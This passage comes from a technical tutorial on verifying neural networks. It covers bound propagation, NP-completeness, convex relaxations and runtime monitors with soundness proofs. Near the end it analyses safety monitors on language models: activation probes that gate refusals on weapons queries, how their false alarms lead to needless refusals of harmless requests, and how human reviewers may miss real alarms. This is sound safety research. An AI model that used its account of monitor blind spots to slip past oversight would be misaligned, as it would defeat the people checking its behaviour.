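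A ReLU also loses nothing if its input is never negative, or never positive, because it then passes the input through unchanged or always outputs zero. Verifiers call a unit unstable if its input v ranges over an interval [l, u] with l below zero and u above it. The graph of the ReLU then has a bend, and the analyser encloses it between two parallel lines with slope λ = u/(u − l):

λv ≤ ReLU(v) ≤ λ(v − l).

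A new symbol stands for the unknown position between the lines. In the running example, x is simply e₁. Both units have l = −1 and u = 1, so λ = ½, and the rule gives

h₁ = ½e₁ + ¼ + ¼e₂,

h₂ = −½e₁ + ¼ + ¼e₃.

When the analyser adds the two, the e₁ terms cancel and leave y = ½ + ¼e₂ + ¼e₃. This lies between 0 and 1, so the analyser has found the exact range and proved the network safe.

A drawback of the parallel lines is that they allow impossible values. At x = −1 the lower line is at −½, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number. The analyser has to carry these values into the next layer.

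### Linear upper and lower bounds

*An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) lets the upper and lower lines have different slopes. Its analyser, DeepPoly, stores two linear bounds on each value, written in terms of earlier values, plus a numeric lower and upper bound. According to Baader and colleagues, the 2018 method CROWN is mathematically identical to DeepPoly.

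For an unstable unit, the upper bound is the straight line that meets the graph of the ReLU at both ends of the interval:

ReLU(v) ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l).

There are two natural lower bounds, 0 and v. DeepPoly keeps the one that leaves the smaller area below the upper line, which is 0 if u ≤ −l and v otherwise. In the running example, this gives

0 ≤ h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2,

0 ≤ h₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2.

The upper bounds add up to 1 because x cancels, so y lies in [0, 1] and the analyser raises no alarm. Either lower bound is sound, but the choice affects precision. With h₁ ≥ x and h₂ ≥ 0, the analyser could prove only that y is at least −1.

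In a deeper network, the analyser works backwards from the value it is bounding. It replaces each term with a bound written using the previous layer's values, and repeats this until only the inputs remain. For an upper bound, it uses the upper line for terms with positive coefficients and the lower line for those with negative ones. Dependencies can then cancel across several layers.

*Static Analysis of Neural Networks* (Urban, 2020), a lecture, works through small classifiers in which one output must always exceed the other. In the first, interval analysis bounds the two outputs by [0, 10] and [−4, 4], which overlap. Keeping weighted sums as formulas in the inputs narrows these ranges to [2, 8] and [−1, 1], which proves the property. The same method fails on a deeper classifier because it discards the formula at every unstable unit, giving overlapping ranges of [0, 5] and [0, 1]. DeepPoly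 keeps linear bounds through the unstable unit and proves the property with ranges of [2, 5] and [0, 1].

Linear bounds are not always exact. Singh and colleagues use a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both in [−1, 1]. One of its values is ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which has a true maximum of 2. Intervals give an upper bound of 4, because each term is at most 2. DeepPoly bounds each term from above with a line, and the two lines add up to x₁ + 2, which is at most 3.

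### Splitting the problem

Branch and bound reduces false alarms by dividing the problem into easier pieces. The analyser first bounds what the network can compute on the whole input set. If the bounds rule out danger, it stops. If it finds a dangerous input, for example by testing some points, it reports that input. Otherwise, it splits the set and repeats the process on each piece.

In the running example, one split at x = 0 is enough to get exact bounds on y, even with intervals. For x in [−1, 0], h₁ is always 0 and h₂ lies in [0, 1], so y lies in [0, 1]. For x in [0, 1], h₂ is always 0 and h₁ lies in [0, 1], so y again lies in [0, 1]. The bounds are exact on both pieces because neither contains an unstable unit, and together the pieces cover every input.

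An analyser can divide the inputs into smaller sets. For example, Singh and colleagues prove that a classifier keeps its answer for a rotated image by dividing the range of angles into small intervals and proving the result for each one. An analyser can also choose an unstable unit and treat v ≤ 0 and v ≥ 0 as separate cases. Once it has done this for every unstable unit, each case contains only linear operations, and a linear program (a standard method for optimising under linear constraints) gives the exact answer. Splitting on units therefore always finishes with a proof or a dangerous input, but a network with N unstable units can require 2ᴺ cases.

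The figures below are rough worst-case counts of multiplications for a network with L layers of n units. An ordinary run needs about Ln². Zonotope analysis needs more because every unstable unit can add a symbol, which the analyser then carries through all later layers. Linear bound analysis needs more because the analyser substitutes backwards from every layer.

| Method | Range of y (true range [0, 1]) | Range in the two-input example (true range [0, 2]) | Cost |
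|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | [0, 2] | [0, 4] | about 2Ln² |
| Zonotopes | [0, 1] | [−1, 3] | on the order of L²n³ |
| Linear bounds | [0, 1] | [0, 3] | on the order of L²n³ |
| Branch and bound | [0, 1], from 2 cases | [0, 2], from 4 cases | up to 2ᴺ times the cost of one case |

Good solvers often avoid most of the cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables and allows them to disagree temporarily. It corrects the disagreements one by one, using an extension of the simplex method for linear programs, and splits a unit into cases only after correcting it too many times. The paper applies this method to 45 prototype networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs, so there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases to list. Reluplex proved several properties, including that a network always reports no conflict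 when the other aircraft is far enough away.

### Why exact verification is NP-complete

Every known method takes exponential time on some networks. Katz and colleagues consider the problem of deciding whether a ReLU network, given linear limits on its inputs and outputs, has an input within the limits whose output is also within the limits. If the output limits describe the danger, any such input is dangerous. They argue that this problem is NP-complete. For an NP-complete problem, a computer can quickly verify a yes answer when given suitable evidence, and a fast method for solving the problem would give a fast method for every other problem whose yes answers can be verified this way.

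The second half of the argument turns a well-known hard problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and the problem is to find true and false values that satisfy every clause. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, and replace "not r" with 1 − r. For a clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃, the network computes

c = 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃).

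For each clause, the network computes 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. It then adds up the results for all m clauses, and an output of m counts as dangerous. A dangerous input therefore exists exactly when some choice of values satisfies the formula.

However, a network's inputs need not be 0 or 1. If every input is ½, the three terms of each clause add up to 1.5, so every c is 1, even when the formula has no solution. Katz and colleagues add a small network meant to keep each input near 0 or 1. It computes max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) for a small ε, and they require the result to lie between 0 and ε. At x = ½ the result is 0, so the condition still allows ½.

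*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired the proof, and the result still holds. A shifted copy of the running example is enough to fix this gap. For x between 0 and 1, ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(½ − x) equals ½ only at x = 0 and x = 1, so requiring an output of ½ for each input excludes all values between 0 and 1.

The first half of the argument also had a flaw. Katz and colleagues used the dangerous input itself as evidence that one exists, but *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) points out that guessing real numbers only works if there is a bound on their length when written out. The evidence can instead be a list of which ReLUs are active, because a linear program can then quickly find a dangerous input that matches the list.

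Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and even when the weights and constants take only three values: a negative number, zero and a positive number.

A check can be both sound and fast on every network, as intervals are, but the theorem implies that any such check must raise false alarms on some networks unless every problem in NP has a fast solution. The theorem concerns the worst case, and Reluplex's results show that trained networks can be much easier to check. A single input can demonstrate danger, whereas a proof of safety may have to cover exponentially many cases.

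### What convex shapes leave out

Without splitting, all the methods above describe the possible values with a convex shape, one that contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. Convex shapes are popular because computers can optimise over them efficiently, but they limit precision.

The smallest convex shape containing all input-output pairs of a single unstable ReLU is a triangle. Its sides are DeepPoly's upper line and the two lower bounds, 0 and v. DeepPoly keeps only one of the lower bounds because the number of constraints could otherwise grow exponentially with depth. No convex method that treats each ReLU separately can be more precise than the triangle, a limit researchers call the single-neuron convex barrier.

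The barrier does not affect the running example, where the triangle gives the exact range. Baader and colleagues prove that every convex function of one input made of finitely many straight pieces can be computed by some network that the triangle analyses exactly. With two inputs, even max(x₁, x₂) has no finite ReLU network for which the triangle finds the exact range on every box of inputs. This is surprising because the maximum never falls when an input rises, so evaluating it at just two corners of a box gives its exact range there.

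*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) shows how to remove the error in this case. The maximum can be written as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs in [0, 1]. The triangle allows the ReLU to be as large as (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2, so the bound on the sum is (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5. But the ReLU can never exceed 1 − x₂, because both 0 and x₁ − x₂ are at most 1 − x₂. Adding x₂ to this limit bounds the sum by exactly 1. The triangle cannot express this constraint because it relates the ReLU's output only to the difference x₁ − x₂, not to x₂ on its own.

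Methods that treat several values in a layer together, as this one does, are called multi-neuron relaxations. They are more precise but take considerably more computation. Mao and colleagues prove that these methods are inexact for some networks, even when they consider all the units in a layer at once.

The running example shows why. One of h₁ and h₂ is always zero, so they never both exceed 0.4. Suppose that both exceeding 0.4 would be dangerous. The network can produce the pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1), so any convex shape that contains all the possible pairs also contains their midpoint (½, ½), and a check based on that shape must raise a false alarm. The problem did not affect the bound on y, because a sum is linear and reaches its highest value over a convex shape at a corner. Every corner of the smallest convex shape containing the possible pairs is a pair the network can produce. When the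 later layers are not linear, their highest or lowest value can occur at a point such as (½, ½) that the network never reaches.

Mao and colleagues construct a network whose output is never below 1, although even the best method that handles one layer at a time gives a lower bound of 0 or less. They can make the error as large as they like by scaling up the final weights. For any fixed fraction of the layers less than the whole, a method that handles that fraction jointly still fails on some network. They prove this by inserting layers that only copy their inputs, which separate the two parts of the network that the method would need to consider together. Similar results hold for other common functions used in place of the ReLU, including the sigmoid. They have formalised all their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step.

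For any continuous function made of linear pieces, there is a network that computes it and that the best layer-by-layer multi-neuron method can analyse exactly. The triangle relaxation can't achieve this even for the maximum of two numbers. However, the proof builds the network by adding layers that cut off outputs outside the true range, so an engineer would need to know that range beforehand. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a practical algorithm.

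The result about splitting is more promising. An analyser that splits unstable units can stop working on a case once every layer maps it to a convex shape, which may happen while some units are still unstable. Multi-neuron bounds therefore need no more cases than single-neuron bounds in the worst case, and exponentially fewer in one example. Each case takes longer with multi-neuron bounds, so they save time overall only if they reduce the number of cases enough.

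### Rules written by language models

Every new kind of unit needs its own rule, and a mistake in one rule can make the whole analysis miss dangerous cases. Writing the rules takes expert work. *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (Gu, Singh and Singh, 2025) uses language models to write them.

A model receives a description of the function and the abstract domain, and proposes several rules in a small programming language designed for this purpose. A validator looks for errors such as undefined names, and a second model tries to fix them. ProveSound then checks whether a rule is sound for every possible input shape, using Z3, a program that either proves a logical statement or looks for a counterexample. If the proof succeeds, the search ends. Otherwise, the system measures how far the rule's bounds fall short at sampled points and returns the best attempt to the model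 with its counterexamples.

One test concerned HardSigmoid, which is 0 below −3, 1 above 3 and a straight line in between. According to Gu and colleagues, nobody had published a DeepPoly rule for it that was sound for all inputs. For intervals that extend beyond both −3 and 3, one model proposed a single line from 0 at the left end to 1 at the right end, as both the upper and the lower bound. On the interval [−4, 4], this line is 0.875 at x = 3, but HardSigmoid is already 1 there. The upper bound is therefore too low, and an analyser that used it could miss a dangerous case. The model found a sound rule after further rounds, and GPT-5 found one without any counterexamples.

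Where experts had already written a rule, GPT-5's rules certified exactly the same share of test images in every comparison. Gu and colleagues prove that the search finds a sound rule in finitely many steps if each step reduces the measured error by at least a fixed amount. However, the language model may fail to reduce the error, in which case the system gives up after a set number of attempts. Because soundness depends on the proof by Z3, an unreliable model affects only whether the system finds a rule.

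Z3 could not handle three of the functions, GELU, ELU and the sigmoid, so Gu and colleagues checked those rules by hand. GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, falls to about −0.17 near x = −0.75 before it starts to rise. The rule for GELU wrongly treats it as always rising, and takes its values at the two ends of the input interval as its lowest and highest values. For inputs from −2 to 1, the rule gives a lowest value of about −0.05 and so leaves out values that the unit can produce. An analysis that uses this rule is not sound, and the reported results for GELU networks, such as 94% of test images certified on one of them, are not guarantees. A sound rule could use the larger end value as the highest value. For the lowest, it could use −0.17 if the interval contains the minimum, and the smaller end value otherwise.

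## Turning the bounds into a runtime monitor

The bounds in the previous section cover every input in a set, and for a large set they are often too loose to prove safety. A monitor has an easier task because it checks one input at a time and can use the activations that input produces. Several well-known monitors accept any activations that resemble those seen in training. This limits false alarms, but such a monitor can still miss a dangerous input. To prevent misses, an engineer has to prove beforehand that every activation the monitor accepts leads to a safe output.

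### Enclosing the activations seen in training

*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) describes a monitor that records only which ReLUs in a late layer are active. For each class, it stores the on-off pattern of every training image that the network classified correctly. At run time, it raises an alarm if a new image's pattern is not stored for the predicted class. A layer of 40 units has about a trillion possible patterns, so ordinary images often produce new ones and trigger alarms. To reduce these alarms, the monitor can also accept patterns that differ from a stored one in a few units.

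The table gives the results for a network that reads handwritten digits and misclassifies 1.19% of the validation images. The last column can be calculated from that rate and the two columns before it.

| Units allowed to differ | Images that raise an alarm | Share of alarms that are misclassified images | Share of misclassified images that raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% |
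| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% | 16% |

Cheng and colleagues claim a "sure guarantee" for the monitor, meaning that an alarm always indicates a pattern absent from the stored set. This is soundness in the bug detector's sense. The guarantee doesn't cover the images that the monitor accepts, which include 84% of the network's mistakes when two units are allowed to differ.

Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, use the activation values themselves. For each class, they draw the smallest box around the activations from training. In their two-dimensional example, four training inputs of one class give a pair of units the values (0.3, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.4, 0.48) and (0.52, 0.48), so the box is [0.3, 0.52] by [0.45, 0.51]. The monitor raises an alarm if the network assigns a new input to this class but its activations fall outside the box, such as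 (0.2, 0.4). It accepts an input with activations (0.3, 0.51), although no training input reached that corner.

Let T be the set of inputs used to build the monitor and A the set it accepts. The construction guarantees that

T ⊆ A,

so the monitor never raises an alarm on an input from T. Soundness is the different requirement A ⊆ S, where S is the set of safe cases. More training data can only enlarge the boxes, which removes false alarms and may add misses. *Outside the Box* acknowledges that an input of an unknown class can land inside a box, and suggests running a second kind of detector alongside.

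A tighter shape also gives the monitor more false alarms and fewer misses, because the monitor accepts only what falls inside the shape. The effect on false alarms is the opposite in program analysis, where Astrée raises an alarm if its over-approximation includes an error state, so a tighter shape produces fewer false alarms.

*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) extends the guarantee to inputs near the training data. Cheng had tried monitors on a laboratory race track, where slight changes in lighting could trigger alarms. His solution applies the interval analysis from the previous section to each training input. For every monitored unit, it computes a range that contains all the values the unit can take when each input coordinate changes by at most Δ. The monitor accepts any value in that range. If it raises an alarm, no training input lies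 within Δ of the current one.

On the race track, this reduced false alarms from 0.62% to 0.125%, and the monitor detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before. Some other monitors had no false alarms, but they hardly ever raised an alarm. The interval analysis is sound, but it errs only by accepting too much, so loose bounds make this monitor miss cases it should flag rather than raise false alarms.

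### Proving the accepted region safe

The construction that prevents misses comes from *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, the 2019 paper that defines a dangerous output by linear inequalities. The first step is to choose a layer. Its activations on input x are h(x), and the remaining layers compute g, so the network's output is g(h(x)). The second step is to choose a region V of activation values.

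1. Before deployment, prove that g(v) is safe for every v in V.
2. At run time, raise an alarm whenever h(x) lies outside V.

The monitor is sound. If it accepts x, then h(x) lies in V, so the output g(h(x)) is safe by step 1.

In this assume-guarantee argument, the offline proof assumes that the activations lie in V, and the monitor checks that assumption for each input. The proof does not depend on the layers before the monitored one, so they can be of any size and contain any kind of unit. It also holds for every input, including images from a faulty camera and images designed by an attacker, as long as the danger depends only on the output.

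The paper takes V from the training data, as the box monitors do. If the proof succeeds, the monitor has both guarantees, T ⊆ A ⊆ S. At run time, the monitor is the same program as a box monitor, and only the offline proof makes it sound. The proof would fail if any training input led to a dangerous output, because that input's activations would lie in V.

An engineer could instead compute V by bounding the earlier layers over all possible images, with every pixel free to take any value, and then no monitor would be necessary. But according to the paper, verification then always finds counterexamples that look nothing like a road, such as images without texture, and experts dismiss them.

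In the running example, h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(−x), and the output y = h₁ + h₂ is dangerous when it exceeds 1.5. Let V be the box [0, 0.75] by [0, 0.75]. Interval arithmetic gives y ≤ 1.5 on this box, so the proof succeeds. The monitor accepts x from −0.75 to 0.75. If x is drawn uniformly from [−1, 1], the monitor raises an alarm 25% of the time, and every alarm is false because y never exceeds 1.

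No other single box accepts a larger share of the inputs. A box [0, a] by [0, b] passes the proof only if a + b ≤ 1.5, and it accepts only inputs from −b to a. That interval has length a + b, so it covers at most 1.5 of the total length of 2, or 75%.

One remedy is to take the larger box [0, 1] by [0, 1] and add the constraint h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1.5. The safety proof is then immediate, and the monitor accepts every x in [−1, 1]. Another is to use two boxes, [0, 1] by [0, 0.5] and [0, 0.5] by [0, 1]. Interval bounds prove each box safe, and every x in [−1, 1] produces a pair (h₁, h₂) in at least one of them, because one of the two units is always zero. Both monitors still raise an alarm if a faulty sensor reports x = 1.8, which would make y dangerous.

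Nobody can find such regions in a real network by inspection. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes a NASA tool that searches for them. The tool trains a decision tree to predict a property of the network's output from its activations. Each path through the tree is a list of limits on individual units, and an exact solver then tries to prove that these limits imply the property.

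For a network that reads handwritten digits, one rule consisted of twelve limits on the ten values of the last layer. In 15 seconds, the solver proved that the network answers "5" whenever the rule holds, within the ranges spanned by the training images that satisfied it. The rule covered about 78% of the fives in the test data, so a monitor that accepted only inputs covered by the rule would reject more than a fifth of the fives. For a rule for the digit 2, in the layer before, the solver ruled out six of the nine other answers and ran out of time on the remaining three.

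The tool can also apply its rules at run time without proving them, but unproven rules are only predictions. One rule for recognising correct answers from CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, made no errors on its training images. On new images, only 67% of the answers the rule marked as correct were correct.

### What the proof achieved on Audi's network

The 2019 paper applies the construction to a network from Audi that takes camera images and outputs the next waypoint and direction for a car to follow. The images came from a stretch of the A9 motorway in Germany, in different lanes and weather conditions. The team proved that the network cannot output "steer far left" when the road bends right, provided the monitor raises no alarm. They could not prove that it never outputs "straight ahead" on such a road. They suspect the network is at fault, in which case a more precise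 analysis would not help.

Boxes were usually too coarse, as in the running example, so the team also recorded the smallest and largest difference between neighbouring units in the layer. Suppose two units each range from 0 to 1 in training but never differ by more than 0.1. The box contains the point (1, 0), which is far from every training image, but a limit on the difference excludes it. Which constraints help depends on what the later layers compute. In the running example, a limit on h₁ − h₂ would not help, because the difference is zero at the problematic corner (1, 1).

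The paper reports no false alarm rate for the monitor on the Audi network. The proof covers only images whose activations stay inside V, so without that rate it is hard to judge how useful the proof would be on the road.

### When a trained classifier supplies the specification

In the Audi specification, a small trained network detects whether the road bends to the right, using the same late-layer activations as the monitor. Its output c(v) is 1 if it detects a right-hand bend from the activations v. The solver then has to show that no v in V has both c(v) = 1 and a dangerous output g(v).

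The classifier c must be correct on every image for the result to be a proof about roads that bend to the right. The paper calls this assumption perfect generalisation. It requires c to make no errors on the training data and assumes that c makes none on any other image.

If c finds a right-hand bend where there is none, the solver must prove the output safe for extra cases, which makes the proof harder but does not weaken it. If c overlooks a bend, the proof does not cover that image. Let γ be the probability that an image shows a right-hand bend that c overlooks. The paper concludes that the guarantee holds only with probability 1 − γ, provided that the images used to train c are themselves safe. If 10% of images show such a bend and c overlooks 1% of those, γ is 0.1%. A measured value of γ applies only to the mix of images used to measure it.

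The overlooked images are probably also the most likely to be dangerous. If glare causes the early layers to process a right-hand bend as a left-hand one, the late activations resemble those for a left-hand bend. The network then steers left, and the classifier, which reads the same activations, doesn't detect a right-hand bend. The activations may lie well inside V, in which case the monitor accepts the image.

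*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) recommends training such a classifier on different data from the network under verification, to avoid systematic errors. In its example, a separate network recognises stop signs in the camera picture. Training the two networks separately makes shared errors less likely, but a proof then has to relate them through the picture itself, so it can no longer ignore the early layers.

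Some properties are not available in late layers. When the Audi team tried to recognise traffic in adjacent lanes from the late activations, the classifier did little better than chance. Their explanation is that a network trained to output a waypoint discards whatever it does not need for that task. Reading an earlier layer might recover the property, but the proof would be harder because more of the network would lie between the monitor and the output.

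### Dangers that a single output does not reveal

The constraint h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1.5 removed every false alarm in the running example, but h₁ + h₂ is the output, so the monitor just repeated the last layer and compared the result with the limit. When the limit is on the output, a program could wait for the output and check it exactly, so a verified region offers only a slightly earlier warning.

The same is largely true of the Audi specification. A program could run the classifier c on each image and raise an alarm if c detects a right-hand bend while the network's output is to steer far left. This check depends on c just as the proof does. The proof also shows, before anyone drives the car, that this alarm cannot occur while the activations stay in V.

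Verified regions are more useful when checking an output is slow. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Corsi, Amir and colleagues trained agents to reach a target without hitting obstacles. The five best had no collisions in 100 random trials, yet a verifier found inputs that would make each one hit a wall. A shield, a program that checks every action and replaces unsafe ones, prevented all collisions. It changed only 5% to 11% of the agents' actions but made them 31 to 40 times slower.

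Corsi and colleagues divide the input domain into small regions and use a sound verifier to prove some of them safe. The shield runs only in the regions that were not proved safe. A false alarm then takes some computing time, but the agent can continue.

*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) uses a similar arrangement for robots controlled by large models. The large model passes a short list of numbers to a small network, which computes the action from them and from distance or position sensor readings. A final function keeps each of the numbers between −1 and 1, so this part of the assumption holds by design, and the analysis of the small network covers anything the large model could pass to it.

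In three simulated tasks, the analysis certified between 78.9% and 99.4% of the small network's input domain, and a shield handled the rest. The robots committed no violations in the tests, and the shield replaced at most 1.13% of actions. However, the certificate is not sound, because it is statistical and aims for 99.99% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified volume is unsafe. It also covers only dangers that the sensors can measure, which excludes the paper's example of a glass placed too near the edge of a table.

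### Deriving the monitor from what happens next

The best reason not to rely on a fixed output limit is that the harm may come later. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, study an experimental system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. A 24-layer network, TaxiNet, takes a camera image and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading. A conventional controller uses these estimates to command the aircraft to go straight, turn left or turn right. The aircraft is in danger if it is more than 8 metres from the centreline or more than 35 degrees off course. No estimate is dangerous in itself, but if the network wrongly estimates that the aircraft is on the centreline and pointing straight, the aircraft can go off the taxiway.

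The team, from NASA, Carnegie Mellon University and Boeing, built a finite model of the controller and the aircraft's movement that leaves out the network and lets its estimates take any value. An algorithm then works backwards from the dangerous states and finds every sequence of estimates that could lead to one. The remaining sequences form the weakest assumption, so the modelled system is safe if and only if the network produces only these sequences. The monitor follows the estimates and raises an alarm at the first one that breaks the assumption.

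The soundness proof is the same as before, except that the boundary has moved. The whole network now comes before the monitor, and the controller and the aircraft come after it. V is now a set of sequences.

In the smallest version, the distance is in a left, centre or right band and the heading is left, straight or right. This gives nine estimates, and three of them lead to each command. The aircraft starts in the centre, pointing straight. Suppose a wrong estimate makes the controller turn right, which puts the aircraft in the right band, pointing right. Going straight would now take it off the taxiway, and another right turn would take it too far off course. The monitor therefore accepts only the three estimates that lead to a left turn. It rejects "on the centreline, pointing straight", which it would have accepted one step earlier.

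The model has 99 states, but the monitor needs only seven, one for each position the modelled aircraft can reach without entering a dangerous state. In effect, the monitor calculates the aircraft's position from the commands since the start, which is possible because the model's movements are fully predictable. The guarantee holds in any light and for any perception network, however inaccurate. But a gust of wind or a wet surface could put the real aircraft in a different position from the model's, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

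A monitor that also had access to the aircraft's true position could generally be more permissive, but the system uses a network because it lacks that information. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that engineers cannot monitor every property they can verify, and that a monitor is only as valid as the representations it reads. The version with true positions can still serve as requirements for the network. For example, if the aircraft is in the right band and pointing right, the network must give one of three estimates, two of which are slightly wrong but harmless. Păsăreanu and colleagues report that their industrial partner uses these requirements in development.

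The method scales well for this system. With 101 distance bands instead of three, there are 303 possible estimates and the model has 92,709 states. The monitor has 301 states and took 82 seconds to build on a laptop.

An alarm is useful only if the system can still do something safe. The taxiing model treats an alarm as an abort, which assumes that the aircraft can stop in time. Henzinger and colleagues' spacecraft monitor looks ahead so that a fail-safe can take over before the craft leaves the certified region.

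How often the taxiing monitor would interrupt the aircraft depends on the network. Păsăreanu and colleagues measured the errors of two versions of TaxiNet on 11,108 images and computed the probability of an alarm. For both versions, it approaches 1 as the journey gets longer, but much more slowly for the more accurate one. According to the error rates in the paper, the first estimate from the starting position makes the aircraft turn right about 29% of the time. The next estimate then fails to turn it back about 26% of the time, so the chance of an alarm within two steps is already roughly 8%. In the model, each alarm comes just before a command that would have put the aircraft in danger, so the alarms are not false and only a better network can reduce them.

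In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) replace the worst-case guarantee with a bound on the probability that the system fails. They describe perception by its measured error rates in each of several environments, and the bound holds however the environment changes among them. It takes into account that a good network is usually right, but it depends on how well the recorded images represent each environment.

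## Working out the cost of false alarms

A monitor can be sound and still interrupt so many safe runs that nobody will use it. How bad this gets depends on two numbers: the fraction p of runs that are dangerous, and the false alarm rate f, the fraction of safe runs that raise an alarm. A sound check catches every dangerous run, so

share of alarms that are real = p / (p + f(1 − p)).

Suppose a model handles one million runs a day, ten of them dangerous, and a sound monitor has a false alarm rate of 1%. The monitor raises an alarm on all ten dangerous runs and on about 10,000 safe ones, so only about one alarm in a thousand is real.

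The share changes enormously with the rarity of the danger.

| Dangerous runs per million | False alarms at f = 1% | Share of alarms that are real at f = 1% | Share that are real at f = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 9,990 | 9% | 91% |
| 10,000 | 9,900 | 50% | 99% |
| 100,000 | 9,000 | 92% | 99.9% |

About half the alarms are real when the false alarm rate, f, equals the share of runs that are dangerous, p. If ten runs in a million are dangerous, f has to be 0.001% to reach that point. Test sets can hide how many alarms would be false when dangerous runs are rare, because they often contain as many dangerous cases as safe ones. On such a set, 99% of the alarms from the monitor with the 1% false alarm rate would be real.

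### What an alarm sets off

If every alarm leads to a refusal, 10,000 harmless requests a day go unanswered. If a person instead spends five minutes reviewing each alarm, the operator needs about 104 reviewers working eight-hour days, who together spend 83 hours for each dangerous run they find. Review also weakens the guarantee, which covers the monitor but not the reviewer. After dismissing hundreds of false alarms, a reviewer may well dismiss a real one. If reviewers wrongly dismiss 5% of real alarms, a dangerous run gets through every two days on average.

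A third possibility is to hand the run to a slower but safer system. If that system needs ten times the computing of an ordinary run, sending it 1% of runs adds about 10% to the total computing, and users still get their answers. The guarantee then depends on the slower system being safe in the cases it receives.

Let H be the harm that one dangerous run does and c the cost of one false alarm, in the same units. The monitor prevents more harm than it costs if

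pH > f(1 − p)c.

In the example, H has to be more than 1,000 times c. Reducing the burden of each false alarm by a factor of 100 helps exactly as much as making false alarms 100 times rarer, and it is often easier.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) use this in a filter that stops Anthropic's Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe reads the model's activations during every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, itself a language model. A weighted combination of the two scores decides whether to refuse. The system refuses only 0.05% of queries, so about 99% of the probe's alarms end without a refusal. Refusing every exchange the probe flags would be intolerable, but using the probe to trigger a second check adds very little computation, because the probe reads activations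 the model has already computed. Anthropic puts the extra computing for the whole system at about 1%.

### Three causes of false alarms

The network that computes y = |x| from h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x) can illustrate all three causes of false alarms. Let x range from −2 to 2, and let y be dangerous above 1.5, so inputs from −1.5 to 1.5 are safe.

An imprecise analysis can cause false alarms. The monitor that limits both h₁ and h₂ to 0.75 accepts only inputs from −0.75 to 0.75, so it raises an alarm on half the safe inputs. The engineer can remove all these false alarms by replacing the monitor's box with two regions, one where h₂ is 0 and h₁ is at most 1.5, and one where h₁ is 0 and h₂ is at most 1.5. Both regions can be proven safe with interval arithmetic.

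A monitor can also raise false alarms because the layer it reads lacks the information needed to tell safe inputs from dangerous ones. Suppose the monitor reads only h₁, which is 0 for every negative input, safe or dangerous. A sound monitor has to raise an alarm whenever h₁ is 0, so it can accept at most the positive inputs up to 1.5. It too stops half the safe inputs, and the only remedy is to read h₂ as well.

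False alarms can come from a specification that covers more than the harmful cases. Suppose harm occurs only when y exceeds 1.8, but the engineers set the limit at 1.5 to leave a margin. Even an exact check of that limit stops one in six harmless inputs. These alarms are correct under the specification and count as false only because the inputs are harmless.

The following questions identify the cause of an alarm on a harmless case x:

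1. Does x break the rule as written? If so, the specification is too wide.
2. If not, does some dangerous case in the domain give the monitor the same values as x? If so, the monitored layer lacks the information.
3. If neither is true, the analysis is imprecise, because a perfect analysis of the same values would have accepted x.

The second question can be hard to answer, since failing to find such a case does not prove that none exists. If the rule is a limit on the output and the monitor reads a whole layer, the answer is always no, so no search is needed. For a trained monitor, a practical test is to train another probe on the same activations with better labels. When Schwarz did this with matched pairs, the new probes succeeded, so the original examples were at fault. When the Audi team could barely detect traffic in adjacent lanes from a late layer, the problem was more likely the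 layer than the examples. A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a different classifier might still find the information.

Each remedy has a drawback. Richer shapes and more splitting reduce imprecision but take more computing. Narrowing the specification adds almost no computing, but it may let real harm through, so someone who understands the harm should make that decision. If the layer lacks the necessary information, the monitor can read more layers, or the operator can supply what no layer contains. Anthropic supplies such information for two versions of one model that it launched in June 2026. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, has safeguards against cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 has those safeguards lifted and is available only to approved organisations, mainly ones that defend computer systems. Approval establishes that the user is authorised, which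 the text of a request cannot do.

*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) divides a classifier's errors in a comparable way. Better training can remove some errors, and a better architecture can remove others. The rest is the Bayes error, which arises when the same input can have different correct labels, for example because people disagree about an image. Collecting different data can reduce this error, though training cannot. Similarly, only changing what the monitor reads can remove false alarms caused by missing information.

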